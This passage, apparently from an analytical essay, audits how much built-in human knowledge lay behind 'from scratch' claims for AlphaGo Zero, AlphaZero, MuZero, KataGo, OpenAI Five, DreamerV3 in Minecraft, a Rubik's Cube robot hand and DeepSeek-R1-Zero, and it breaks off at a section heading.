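A similar claim about checkers came from Chellapilla and Fogel (1999), in *Evolving neural networks to play checkers without relying on expert knowledge*. They made neural networks compete and eliminated those that played poorly. Their follow-up paper of 2001, *Evolving an Expert Checkers Playing Program without Using Human Expertise*, reports a program that could compete with human experts. The abstract has a narrower claim than the title, that the program used no "features that would normally require human expertise". It still had three kinds of help:

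- The networks evaluated positions for a minimax search, which looks several moves ahead and assumes that each side will choose its best move.
- The program calculated the difference between the two sides' pieces. As *Evaluating a Checker Board with a Feed Forward Neural Network* (2010) explains, this difference is already a simple way to evaluate a position. A king counted as two ordinary pieces at first, though evolution could change this value.
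- The 2001 version had an extra layer that examined smaller sections of the board. According to Skycak (2022), in *Reimplementing Blondie24*, this layer improved the program's play.

A search that only counts pieces can avoid simple losses and capture undefended pieces without learning anything. To measure what evolution added, a researcher could play the evolved network against the same search when it evaluates positions by piece count alone.

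### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero also combined a network with a search, but it used the search to train the network. The network takes a Go position and produces a probability p for every move and an estimate v of the result, where 1 is a certain win and −1 a certain loss. Silver and colleagues trained it by repeating three steps:

1. **Search.** Before each move, the program explores 1,600 imagined continuations, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. When it reaches a position it hasn't seen before, the network evaluates that position, and the program updates the average value of every move that led there.
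2. **Self-play.** The program chooses a move according to how often the search explored each one. It plays both sides until the game ends, and records the result z as 1 or −1.
3. **Training.** The program adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π, the share of the search that each move received, and v moves closer to z. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, it minimises (z − v)² − π · log p.

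At each step of an imagined continuation, the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

where Q is the average value found after that move, P is the network's probability for it, N is how often the search has tried it, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits. Move A has a Q of 0.10, a P of 0.6 and 80 visits, so it scores 0.10 + 0.6 × 10/81 = 0.17. Move B has a Q of 0.05, a P of 0.1 and only 4 visits, so it scores 0.05 + 0.1 × 10/5 = 0.25. The search tries B next, although A looks better so far.

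The search usually finds stronger moves than the network would choose alone. Training shifts the network toward those moves, which gives the next search a better starting point. The network starts with random weights and its evaluations are meaningless, so at first the only reliable information comes from the rules, which determine who won each finished game.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its three-day run. Silver and colleagues also trained a larger version for 40 days and measured its strength with and without search on the Elo scale, where a player rated 200 points higher wins about 75% of the time. The program scored 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The score without search was slightly below that of the 2015 version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion. Search therefore contributed a great deal during play, and it had also contributed during training,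 because the network had learned from the results of searches.

### The published list and what it leaves out

Silver and colleagues list four kinds of domain knowledge in AlphaGo Zero:

- **The rules.** The search uses them to work out the position after each imagined move and to score finished games. The program also knows which moves are legal. A game ends when both players pass or after 722 moves, twice the number of points on the board.
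- **A scoring method.** Training games use Tromp-Taylor scoring, because the usual human methods don't give a clear result if the game stops before the players have settled their borders. The test games used Chinese rules.
- **The shape of the board.** The input is a 19-by-19 image, which suits a convolutional network.
- **Symmetry.** Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change who is winning, so the program could turn every position into eight training examples. The network also sees each position from the point of view of the player about to move.

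The scoring method helps early in training. Players who move at random rarely settle their borders, so under human scoring many early games would have no clear winner to learn from. The symmetries provide extra training data without extra games.

The team also gave AlphaGo Zero no rule against filling in its own "eyes", which keep a group of stones alive. All earlier Go programs had such a rule, but AlphaGo Zero had to learn to avoid these moves itself.

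The list omits tuning, which Silver and colleagues describe in the next paragraph of the paper. Using a network from a preliminary run, they chose the search settings by Gaussian process optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the results so far to decide which settings to try next. Before the 40-day run, they tuned the settings again using the network from the three-day run. Each published run started with random weights, but its search settings contained information from earlier games of Go.

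This omission is consistent with their definition of domain knowledge, since the same settings would at least run on another game. The definition also excludes the general design of the network, which had a large effect on playing strength. Silver and colleagues compared designs by training them on the same self-play games. Using a residual network, a design from image recognition in which layers add to their input instead of replacing it, added more than 600 Elo points. Predicting moves and results with one network instead of two added about another 600. A player with a 600-point advantage wins about 97% of games.

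### Taking more knowledge out

Later that year, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Its designers removed the use of symmetry, because rotating a chess board changes the position. They also reused AlphaGo Zero's search settings instead of tuning them for each game. A separate network learned each game.

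AlphaZero still used the exact rules in its search. The designers also used the rules to decide what the network would see and which moves it could choose:

| Part of the chess input | Planes (8-by-8 grids of numbers) |
|---|---|
| Positions of each side's six kinds of piece, over the last eight positions | 96 |
| How often each of those positions has occurred | 16 |
| Castling rights | 4 |
| Whose turn it is, the move number, and the number of moves without progress | 3 |
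| **Total** | **119** |

Some of these planes encode information that a player couldn't get by looking at the board. For example, a king and rook may be on their starting squares but have lost the right to castle because one of them moved earlier. Go needed only 17 planes.

The network's output covers 4,672 possible chess moves. A typical position has only 30 to 40 legal ones, and the program masks the rest. When the team replaced the original layout of the moves with a plain list, training was slightly slower but the final result was almost identical.

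One setting did differ between games. The program adds random noise to the network's probabilities so that the search tries unexpected moves, and a constant α controls how the noise is spread over the moves. The team set α to 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, in inverse proportion to the typical number of legal moves. With about 35 legal moves in chess and up to 361 points to play on in Go, α multiplied by the number of moves is about 10 in both games. To set α this way, the team had to know how many moves each game usually allows.

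In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and won 90 games against the shogi program Elmo. It also beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40, which shows that a program could reach this level without using Go's symmetries. The result doesn't show that removing them made AlphaZero stronger, because it had played 21 million games of Go in training, over four times as many as its opponent. The chess and shogi results are good evidence that the search settings tuned on Go also work well in other games.

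The next program, MuZero, also removed the rules from the search and replaced them with three learned functions (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*). The first turns the recent positions into a list of numbers. The second takes this list and an imagined move, and produces a new list and a predicted reward. The third estimates the best moves and the likely result from any such list. The functions are trained only to make good predictions over the next five moves, so the numbers don't have to represent a real board.

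| Use of the rules | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Find the position after an imagined move | Rules | Learned |
| Find the legal moves in an imagined position | Rules | Learned |
| Recognise the end of an imagined game | Rules | Learned |
| Find the legal moves in the actual position | Rules | Rules |
| Run and score the actual game | Rules | Rules |

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues say in their abstract that it did so "without any knowledge of the game rules", which is too strong, because the network learns part of the rules from the list of legal moves. The program uses this list to rule out illegal moves in the actual position, so they never occur in the training games, and the network soon learns not to predict them in imagined positions either.

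The designers also used the rules of chess to choose the network's input. They lengthened the history from 8 positions to 100 so that the network could predict draws. A chess game is drawn after 50 moves by each side without progress, and 100 positions are just enough to cover this.

### Putting knowledge back in

Built-in knowledge can help a program learn faster even when the program could succeed without it. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, measured this with KataGo, which also starts from random play and uses no human games. Wu gave it extra inputs, such as how many empty points surround a group of stones and whether the opponent can capture the group in a "ladder", a long chain of forced moves. Ladders are among the first things human players learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training.

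Wu also trained KataGo to predict the final score and who would own each point on the board. In the basic method, the network is trained only on who won, which doesn't identify the part of the board it misjudged. Ownership predictions can be checked point by point, which locates the error.

Wu removed one component at a time in runs of about two days, and estimated how much longer training then took to reach the same strength:

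| What Wu removed | Specific to Go? | Training time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of ownership and score | Yes | 1.65 times as long |
| Go-specific inputs and two small rules about passing | Yes | 1.55 times |
| Layers that combine information from the whole board | No | 1.60 times |
| Using long searches on some moves and short ones on others | No | 1.37 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | No | 1.30 times |
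| A better way to explore unlikely moves | No | 1.25 times |

If the effects multiply, the Go-specific components made KataGo's training about 2.6 times as fast and the general ones about 3.6 times. These figures are rough because the components may interact, but they suggest that knowledge of Go helped but wasn't the main reason for KataGo's efficiency. The general methods may not help equally in every game. According to *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), the best way to divide computing time between playing more games and searching more deeply can differ between Go and chess.

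KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's version of AlphaZero, with about a fiftieth of the computation. By 2022 it was the strongest publicly available Go program, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). Developers with less computing power than DeepMind therefore had a good reason to put some human knowledge back into their systems.

### Marcus's objection and the replies

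The psychologist Gary Marcus disputed DeepMind's description of these programs before MuZero and KataGo appeared. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, writes the abilities of any person or machine as

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

where a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing things, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. Marcus doesn't say how to calculate f, so the formula works as a checklist. A true blank slate would have no r or k and only a minimal a, such as a rule for adjusting weights after a reward.

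AlphaGo Zero's designers built in the convolutional layers, the board, the rules and the tree search, which Marcus counts as both an algorithm and a representational format. They also decided to use symmetry for Go and drop it for chess, which required knowledge of both games. Marcus argues that DQN was closer to a blank slate, since it had no rules, tree search or symmetries. On his account, AlphaGo Zero's success is evidence for "building in the right stuff to begin with".

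DeepMind had already disclosed nearly all of this help. The team's own list includes the rules, the grid and the symmetries, and the tree search is a central part of the paper. This disclosure answers any suggestion that DeepMind hid the help, but it doesn't justify calling the program "tabula rasa" in the abstract, where many readers will see the claim without the list.

Another reply is that one algorithm learned three games. Marcus accepts that the method probably works for other two-player games with no luck or hidden information, but complains that DeepMind had reported no results outside this category, even on Atari. MuZero later filled this gap with a new record on 57 Atari games. People still changed its inputs, discount factor and amount of search for Atari, but kept the main algorithm the same.

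One reply is that removing human knowledge made AlphaGo stronger. AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but it began by learning from human games and also had handmade features. AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11. In a separate test, Silver and colleagues trained an identical network to predict human moves. It was stronger than the self-taught program at first but fell behind within a day. Human games seem to have limited what these programs learned, though the match with Master doesn't separate the effect of the games from that of the features.

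Marcus thought DeepMind was unlikely to do as well if it took out more of the built-in knowledge. He was wrong about the rules inside the search, since MuZero learned a replacement for them and lost no strength. His argument still looks good for the tree search, because AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero all kept it. In one experiment on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced the search with a learning method like DQN's, and the agent learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

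### Which claims survive

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, as claimed, but it was not "tabula rasa" in any ordinary sense. The claim that it had no domain knowledge "beyond game rules" is nearly correct if the rules include their consequences, such as the symmetries. The main exception is the search settings, which DeepMind tuned using earlier networks that had learned Go.

The strategy, however, came from learning, not from the rules or the search. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played to capture as many stones as possible, like a human beginner. Later it discovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and then came to favor previously unknown variations. AlphaZero likewise found the most popular human chess openings by itself.

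AlphaGo Zero's search method, Monte Carlo tree search, was developed by people working on Go. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, dates the method to 2006 and describes how much better it worked in Go than the minimax search that researchers had used since the 1950s. Programmers had spent a decade learning that it worked well for Go before AlphaGo Zero began training from random play.

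## Case: Dota 2, Minecraft and a robot hand

A modern video game or a robot hand doesn't have the few simple rules and obvious list of legal moves that Go has, so researchers have to decide much more about what the agent receives and what it can do.

### OpenAI Five and the game interface

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls a "hero", gathers gold and experience to make it stronger, and tries to destroy the main building in the enemy base. A game takes about 45 minutes. In April 2019 a program called OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 public games online. Human teams abandoned 3,140 of these, and OpenAI Five won 99.0% of the rest.

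*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) presents its result as evidence that self-play can produce superhuman performance on a difficult task. It says the program trained "without any human gameplay data", but a footnote gives one exception, a script that used statistics on what people usually buy to vary the items heroes bought during training. The appendices describe most of the other design choices in detail.

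At each step, the network controlling a hero received about 16,000 numbers from the game's programming interface. These described up to 189 heroes, creatures and buildings, including their positions, their recent health and their distance from the hero. Berner and colleagues used these numbers instead of the screen image because they wanted to study strategy, and because drawing every frame would have multiplied the computation needed. They tried to include only information that a human player could also get. But a person has to click around the map to collect it, while the network received it all at once.

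*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) collects the objections to this. An article on the news site Motherboard called the advantages "basically cheating". The AI researcher Mike Cook pointed to moments when the agents interrupted a spell or combined abilities with timing that seemed impossible for people. OpenAI Five reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, compared with about 250 for a typical person. Berner and colleagues doubt that the interface biased the comparison much, but they didn't test this. Whether or not the matches were fair, the agent never had to learn to recognise a hero in a picture or to judge a distance.

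### What the scripts did

The agent acted on every fourth frame. It chose a main action, such as moving, attacking or casting a spell, and then details such as the target. After filters removed unavailable actions, it had 8,000 to 80,000 options on average, depending on the hero.

Hand-written scripts made four kinds of decision:

- which of a hero's abilities to improve next;
- which items to buy;
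- which items to keep ready for use;
- where to send the courier, a unit that delivers purchases.

Dota 2 players strengthen their heroes mainly by buying items and improving abilities, so the people who scripted these choices for the agent decided an important part of its strategy. Berner and colleagues think the agent could have become stronger by making the choices itself, but they saw no need to change the scripts once the agent was superhuman.

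Giving the agent more control could also make it worse for a while. One script decided when to "buy back" a dead hero, which returns the hero to the game early. When the team handed this decision to the agent all at once, the agent used buyback badly, then adapted its whole strategy to games in which every player used it badly. The team therefore introduced the change in a growing share of the training games.

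OpenAI Five could play only 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes, and its developers removed items that let a player control several units. In a test of early training, using 80 heroes slowed learning by only about 20%. This suggests that the agent could have learned many more heroes, although the slowdown might grow later in training. A separate program chose the heroes before each match. It used the agent's estimates of its chance of winning with each of 4.9 million possible line-ups, and assumed that the opponents would make their best choices.

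### Twenty-one rewards and a test without them

The team wrote the reward at the start of the project, based on its members' knowledge of Dota 2. It had 21 terms, including these:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 |
| Destroying an enemy tower | 2.25 to 4.5, depending on the tower |
| Dying | −1 |
| Gaining a unit of gold | 0.006 |
| Spending a second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 |

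The program subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, so that one team's gain was always the other's loss. It also multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. Without this reduction, rewards from late in the game would have dominated training, because heroes are much more powerful by then and collect more of them.

A setting called "team spirit", τ, determined how much the heroes shared:

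reward for a hero = (1 − τ) × its own reward + τ × the team's average reward

The developers raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training. Heroes therefore learned individual skills first, when it was easier to tell whose action had earned a reward, and later learned to prioritize the team.

The discount factor also changed. It started at 0.9993 in the main comparison experiments, which gave a horizon of about three minutes at 7.5 decisions a second. When Berner and colleagues continued training a skilled agent with horizons of six to twelve minutes, it won more often.

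OpenAI also trained a smaller version whose reward depended only on whether it won or lost. On OpenAI's rating scale, random play scores 0, a simple scripted program about 100, and the version that beat Team OG 254. A lead of about 8 points means winning 80% of games. The agent without the detailed reward reached 155, which surprised the researchers, but it learned much more slowly than the agent with the detailed reward and played the early part of the game less well. An agent can therefore learn to play reasonably well without the detailed reward, but nobody tested whether it could reach champion level that way. The test also lengthened the horizon to an hour, so it didn't completely isolate the effect of the reward.

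The shaped reward didn't perfectly track winning either. While investigating a fault, a team member found that setting 128 of the network's learned numbers to zero made it win about 55% of games against the unchanged version. The total shaped reward stayed about the same, which may be why training had never produced this improvement.

### Starting conditions and ten months of changes

Training games ended by the normal rules, but the team varied how they started. It slightly changed the heroes' starting strength and gold, and chose the heroes at random. It also varied the health of Roshan, a powerful creature worth killing. Early agents always lost to Roshan at full health and would have learned to stay away. Because Roshan sometimes started almost dead, they could discover the benefit of attacking.

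The agents tended to move as a group of five along one of the map's three main paths, which left the resources on the other paths uncollected. The team therefore also assigned heroes to particular paths and penalised them for leaving (the penalty of 0.15 a second in the table). In a later ablation, the change made little difference.

The main training run lasted ten months, during which the team changed the network, its inputs or the game more than twenty times, and it called these changes "surgery". To add an input, for example, the team connected it with weights of zero, so the network behaved exactly as before. Further training could then increase the weights if the input was useful. The team therefore didn't have to restart training after every change, but the final agent is hard to audit because it learned under many different designs.

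Berner and colleagues then trained a new agent, Rerun, from the beginning with the final design. After two months and about a fifth of the original agent's computation, Rerun won more than 98% of games against the original. This is strong evidence that the skill didn't depend on the history of changes. But people had spent ten months improving the final design, and the team says it couldn't have trained Rerun without those lessons, so comparing only the computation used to train the two agents would leave out the human work of finding the design.

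Some of the search was not very systematic. In the last days before a tournament in August 2018, the team repeatedly changed the learning rate by hand, hoping for a sudden improvement. OpenAI Five lost both its games there.

### How Dreamer learned to find diamonds

Minecraft takes place in a randomly generated world of blocks. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone for a better pickaxe, and then find and smelt iron for a third. Experienced players need about 20 minutes. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, published in *Nature* in 2025, describes DreamerV3 as, to its authors' knowledge, the first algorithm to collect diamonds "from scratch without human data or curricula".

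DreamerV3 learns a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. Training repeats three steps:

1. The agent plays and stores its experience. The world model learns to compress each observation into a short code and to predict the next code, the reward and whether the episode will continue.
2. Starting from stored situations, the world model generates short imagined sequences of about 16 steps. One network, the actor, chooses the actions, and another, the critic, estimates the rewards that would follow.
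3. The program adjusts the actor to make actions more likely if they led to more reward than the critic had expected.

The actor can therefore practise without playing every step in Minecraft. During real play it chooses actions directly, without the look-ahead search that AlphaGo Zero uses.

### What the diamond task supplied

The *Nature* abstract describes the challenge as learning "from pixels and sparse rewards", but the agent received more than pixels. Besides a 64-by-64 colour picture, its observation included:

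- the number of each of more than 400 items it was carrying;
- the largest number of each item it had held so far in the episode, which told it which milestones it had reached;
- the item in its hand;
- its health, hunger and breath.

The Minecraft agent chose from 25 actions. Some made a whole tool with one command, whereas a person has to arrange the materials with a mouse. The jump action also moved the agent forward, because it could choose only one action at a time and jumping on the spot wouldn't get it onto a block.

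The biggest change made blocks break faster. A player normally has to hold down the mouse button for up to hundreds of steps to break a block. According to the paper, an untrained agent choosing evenly among 25 actions would have a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶⁰ of choosing the right one 400 times in a row. The environment therefore let blocks break within a few steps. If a block took four steps, the probability would be 1 in 390,625, which is high enough that an agent could succeed during training.

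The paper argues that holding down a button isn't what makes Minecraft interesting. That is a reasonable argument for changing the task, but the change weakens the claim about learning from scratch. The paper says the original behaviour would be "impossible to discover from scratch without priors of how humans use computers". It also mentions a more general solution, letting the agent learn how long to repeat each action.

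The agent earned 1 point the first time in each episode that it obtained each of 12 items: a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and a diamond. It still had to discover how to get each item and how many it needed. But the list marks out the route to a diamond, so "sparse" here means that rewards are rare rather than given only at the end.

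DreamerV3's discount factor shows why the intermediate rewards matter. The factor is 0.997 per step and the agent takes 20 steps a second, so a reward five minutes away keeps only about one 67-millionth of its value. Rewarding only the diamond would give the agent almost no incentive to collect wood at the start. The researchers didn't test DreamerV3 without the intermediate rewards.

Much of this design came from earlier work. MineRL, a set of Minecraft environments for research competitions, provided the basis:

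| Choice | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Rewards for 12 milestones | MineRL, although the DreamerV3 team made them all worth 1 point |
| Making items with a single command | MineRL |
| Faster block breaking | Earlier research that trained agents with a curriculum |
| A single list of 25 actions | The DreamerV3 team, which simplified MineRL's controls |
| No automatic ending when diamond ore breaks | The DreamerV3 team, because MineRL could end the episode before the agent picked up the diamond |

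MineRL's *General Information* page also describes the rewards in its diamond competition as sparse, so the DreamerV3 team was following the benchmark's wording. The team's own episodes ended when the player died or after 30 minutes.

### How often it succeeded

The *Nature* paper reports that every DreamerV3 agent found a diamond within 100 million steps. An earlier version, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), also reports that at the end of training the agents found diamonds in 0.4% of episodes. Both figures are correct, but the first alone could suggest that the agents found diamonds reliably.

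Three other algorithms were trained in the same environment, with the same observations, actions and rewards. DreamerV3 scored an average of 9.1, compared with 7.1 for IMPALA, 6.3 for Rainbow and 5.1 for PPO, and none of the others found a diamond. Hafner and colleagues had tuned IMPALA and Rainbow for Minecraft, while DreamerV3 used the same settings as on more than 150 other tasks. The comparison is good evidence for the algorithm, but it doesn't show how DreamerV3 would have done with slower block breaking or without the inventory data.

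The algorithm was not tuned for the diamond task. According to Scientific American's *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft* (2025), the task was an afterthought, and Danijar Hafner said the team had built the algorithm without it in mind. However, people did play the environment themselves and fix the problems they found.

The article says that DreamerV3 explores everything about the game on its own, whereas researchers had led earlier systems through the steps. This contrast is too strong, because DreamerV3's 12 rewards also indicated which steps to complete. The article reports those rewards but leaves out the inventory data and the faster block breaking. DreamerV3 began with random weights and used no human recordings, but its training setup included human knowledge of the game.

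### Human recordings and the newest results

Video PreTraining (VPT), a system from 2022, first learned to copy people's keyboard and mouse actions and then improved through reinforcement learning. It made items with the mouse and broke blocks at the normal speed. Its designers didn't need to speed up block breaking, because an agent that has learned to copy people already tends to hold down the button that breaks blocks. They still designed a complicated action set, with 121 mouse movements and 4,230 key combinations. VPT used 720 graphics processors for nine days, compared with one for DreamerV3 over the same length of time, but the two systems faced different tasks.

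*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, a later version of Dreamer that learned entirely from recordings, about 2,500 hours of human play, and could obtain diamonds without having practised in the game itself. It used the screen, mouse and keyboard, as VPT did, and had an hour for each attempt. People still set the order of tasks through a fixed sequence of prompts.

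Other agents begin with a language model. Voyager, from 2023, used one to call ready-made commands, such as exploring until it found a resource or mining a given material within 32 metres. It received descriptions of its surroundings instead of pictures. Getting a diamond this way tests planning much more than it tests learning to see and move.

By October 2026, language model agents had gone much further in Minecraft. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) reports that four agents working together finished the game, which requires killing the Ender Dragon. They called the model about 24,000 times and processed about 1.35 billion input tokens (pieces of text) before winning. None of their programs used server commands, which can change the game directly.

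The paper also mentions two community projects that had recently killed the dragon. In one, a single Claude Opus 5 agent used 37 high-level Minecraft tools at normal difficulty. In the other, a planner and a model that selected actions played in a fixed world at the "peaceful" difficulty. Both feats are more impressive than finding a diamond, but they are not evidence about learning from scratch, because the language models had already learned from human writing.

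### The cube and the solver

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz et al., 2019) reports that a humanoid hand solved a Rubik's Cube using models trained only in simulation. A conventional solving program calculated which face to turn next, and the neural network learned how to move the fingers to make each turn.

The abstract describes the task as involving control and state estimation, meaning moving the hand and working out the state of the cube. Neither includes choosing the sequence of turns, though the title could easily lead a reader to credit the network with solving the puzzle as well. The division of labour also made the learning problem easier, because the network could work on one turn at a time instead of discovering a whole solution before it succeeded.

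Separate vision models learned to estimate the state of the cube from camera images, so the control network could learn how to respond to that state without also learning to interpret the images.

To move from simulation to the real hand, the team mainly used *automatic domain randomization*, which trains the models in many versions of the simulator under an increasingly difficult range of conditions. If friction varies between simulations, for example, a policy that works at only one level of friction will often fail. The method automatically sets how much the conditions vary, but people still have to build the simulator and decide which of its properties can change.

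Akkaya and colleagues credit this method and a custom robot platform for the result. They also found that control networks with memory showed signs of learning during an attempt, which let them adjust to the particular hand and cube. Nobody had to program each adjustment, but training in varied simulations favored networks that could adjust.

Berner and colleagues say the team also used behaviour cloning, in which a new network learns to copy an old one, for much the same purpose as their surgery. When the design changed, the new network could therefore inherit the old one's skills without any human demonstrations.

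### What people wrote and what the agents found

The three systems differ in how directly people specified their behaviour:

| System | People or conventional programs decided | People made it easier to discover | The agent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | Purchases, the order of ability upgrades, courier movements | Killing Roshan | When to fight, retreat and move across the map |
| DreamerV3 | Which 12 items earned rewards, how to carry out each crafting command | Breaking blocks | How to find materials and when to make each item |
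| Robot hand | The sequence of face turns | Coping with a real hand after training in simulation | How to move the fingers |

OpenAI Five produced the clearest surprises. It moved heroes between parts of the map more often than people do, attacked with badly injured heroes when the risk was worthwhile, and used up powerful abilities that human players tend to save. No one scripted these behaviors, although Berner and colleagues think the detailed reward probably influenced its style. They also let the agent delay an action by up to three frames for precise timing, but it never learned to use this well, and acting immediately worked better.

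## Case: language models trained by reinforcement learning alone

Language models with "zero" in their names start reinforcement learning with weights already trained on an enormous amount of human writing, whereas AlphaGo Zero, OpenAI Five and DreamerV3 started with random weights. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) defines "zero" training as reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. Developers usually teach a base model to copy worked solutions before reinforcement learning, and "zero" means they skipped that step. A model trained this way doesn't meet the random-weights definition of learning from scratch, and the text it learned from contains many examples of people solving problems.

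The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), also published in *Nature*. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, had 671 billion weights and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. DeepSeek didn't deliberately add text written by AI, but it noticed that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the base model had seen "a significant volume of reasoning trace data" and could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to choose between.

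### How R1-Zero learned

In reinforcement learning terms, the observation is the question plus whatever the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. An episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. DeepSeek used an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which repeats four steps:

1. The program inserts a question into a template and has the model write 16 responses.
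2. A set of rules gives each response a reward, r.
3. The program compares each response with the others by calculating its advantage, A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.
4. It adjusts the weights to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a single correct response among 16 has an advantage of 3.87, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, they have the same reward, so the model has nothing to learn from. GRPO therefore needs a base model that can already solve some of the problems occasionally. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 responses per question, for a total of about 5.3 million responses.

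The template describes a conversation in which an assistant thinks through a problem and then answers it, with markers around the reasoning and the answer. R1-Zero's reward had two equally weighted components. One rewarded a correct final answer or, in programming, code that passed a set of tests. The other rewarded following the format, in particular putting the reasoning between the right markers. DeepSeek didn't reward any particular way of reasoning. But the template called for reasoning and the format reward encouraged it, so the model didn't have to discover that it should reason before answering.

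DeepSeek also needed problems that a program could check. It collected 26,000 maths questions, 17,000 programming contest problems, 8,000 software bugs, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. It left out mathematical proofs because they were hard to check.

On AIME 2024, an American high-school maths competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. The competition took place before the base model's training data ended in July 2024, so the data might have included some of the questions, although DeepSeek tried to filter them out. R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on a Chinese olympiad held after that date, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek-V3, which was built from the same base model by conventional training. This is strong evidence that R1-Zero's improvement was not just from memorised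 answers.

### The claim that reflection emerged

The paper says that R1-Zero "naturally developed" sophisticated ways of reasoning, such as checking its work and trying other approaches. In one response, the model stopped partway through its algebra, wrote that this was an "aha moment", and started again. The team counted ten words associated with reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found that they became five to seven times as common during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

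Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, looked for the same behaviour before reinforcement learning. They gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 maths questions in the R1 template and checked its responses for reflection using a list of phrases and another language model. The base model already wrote things like "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking." R1-Zero reflected more often, so training had amplified the behaviour rather than created it.

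Reflection didn't reliably make R1-Zero's answers more accurate, either. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each question on which the model sometimes reflected. For nearly half of these questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without. Reflection may still have helped the model explore during training.

R1-Zero's responses also became much longer, which the DeepSeek paper attributes "solely" to the model's own adaptation. Liu and colleagues point to another possible cause in GRPO's formula, which divides each response's effect by its length. If two wrong responses have the same advantage but one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000, each token in the longer one gets a tenth of the penalty. The formula therefore favours long wrong answers and short correct ones. When Liu and colleagues trained a small model without this division, its wrong answers became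 much shorter and its accuracy didn't fall.

This bias probably doesn't explain most of the change in R1-Zero. Liu and colleagues found that its correct and wrong answers were each, on average, eight times as long as the base model's, whereas the bias alone should have made correct answers shorter. The comparison is imperfect because R1-Zero's correct answers included answers to harder questions. The growth in length does complicate DeepSeek's word count, since a response eight times as long has more room for words like "check".

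DeepSeek also doubled the length limit at step 8,200, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. The paper says that both accuracy and response length jumped as a result, which contradicts its claim that the growth in length came solely from the model. The sharp rise in the model's use of "wait" came at about the same time. The model had used the word before then, so the new limit can't be the only cause. A training run with a constant limit would show how much the change mattered.

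### How the template changes the starting score

A reported gain depends on the score before training, and a badly chosen template can make that score misleadingly low. Liu and colleagues tested two maths models from Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models, before any reinforcement learning. These are their average scores on five maths benchmarks:

| What the model received | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
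|---|---|---|
| Question in the R1 template | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Question in Qwen's own template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| Question after four worked examples | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| Question alone | 33.1% | 38.2% |

After reinforcement learning with a suitable set of questions, the smaller model reached about 40% with either template or with none. The reported gain would be 32 percentage points for a team that started with the R1 template, but 7 for a team that gave the model the question alone. Most of the larger gain came from reversing the drop in performance that the template had caused.

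Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers included questions joined to their answers in the pre-training text, which would explain why these models answer best without a template. DeepSeek-V3-Base, by contrast, often failed to answer questions without a template, and the R1 template helped. R1-Zero's starting score of 15.6% may therefore be a fairer baseline than the Qwen models' scores with the same template. An auditor should still ask for the base model's score with the best known prompt.

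### What the base model has to bring

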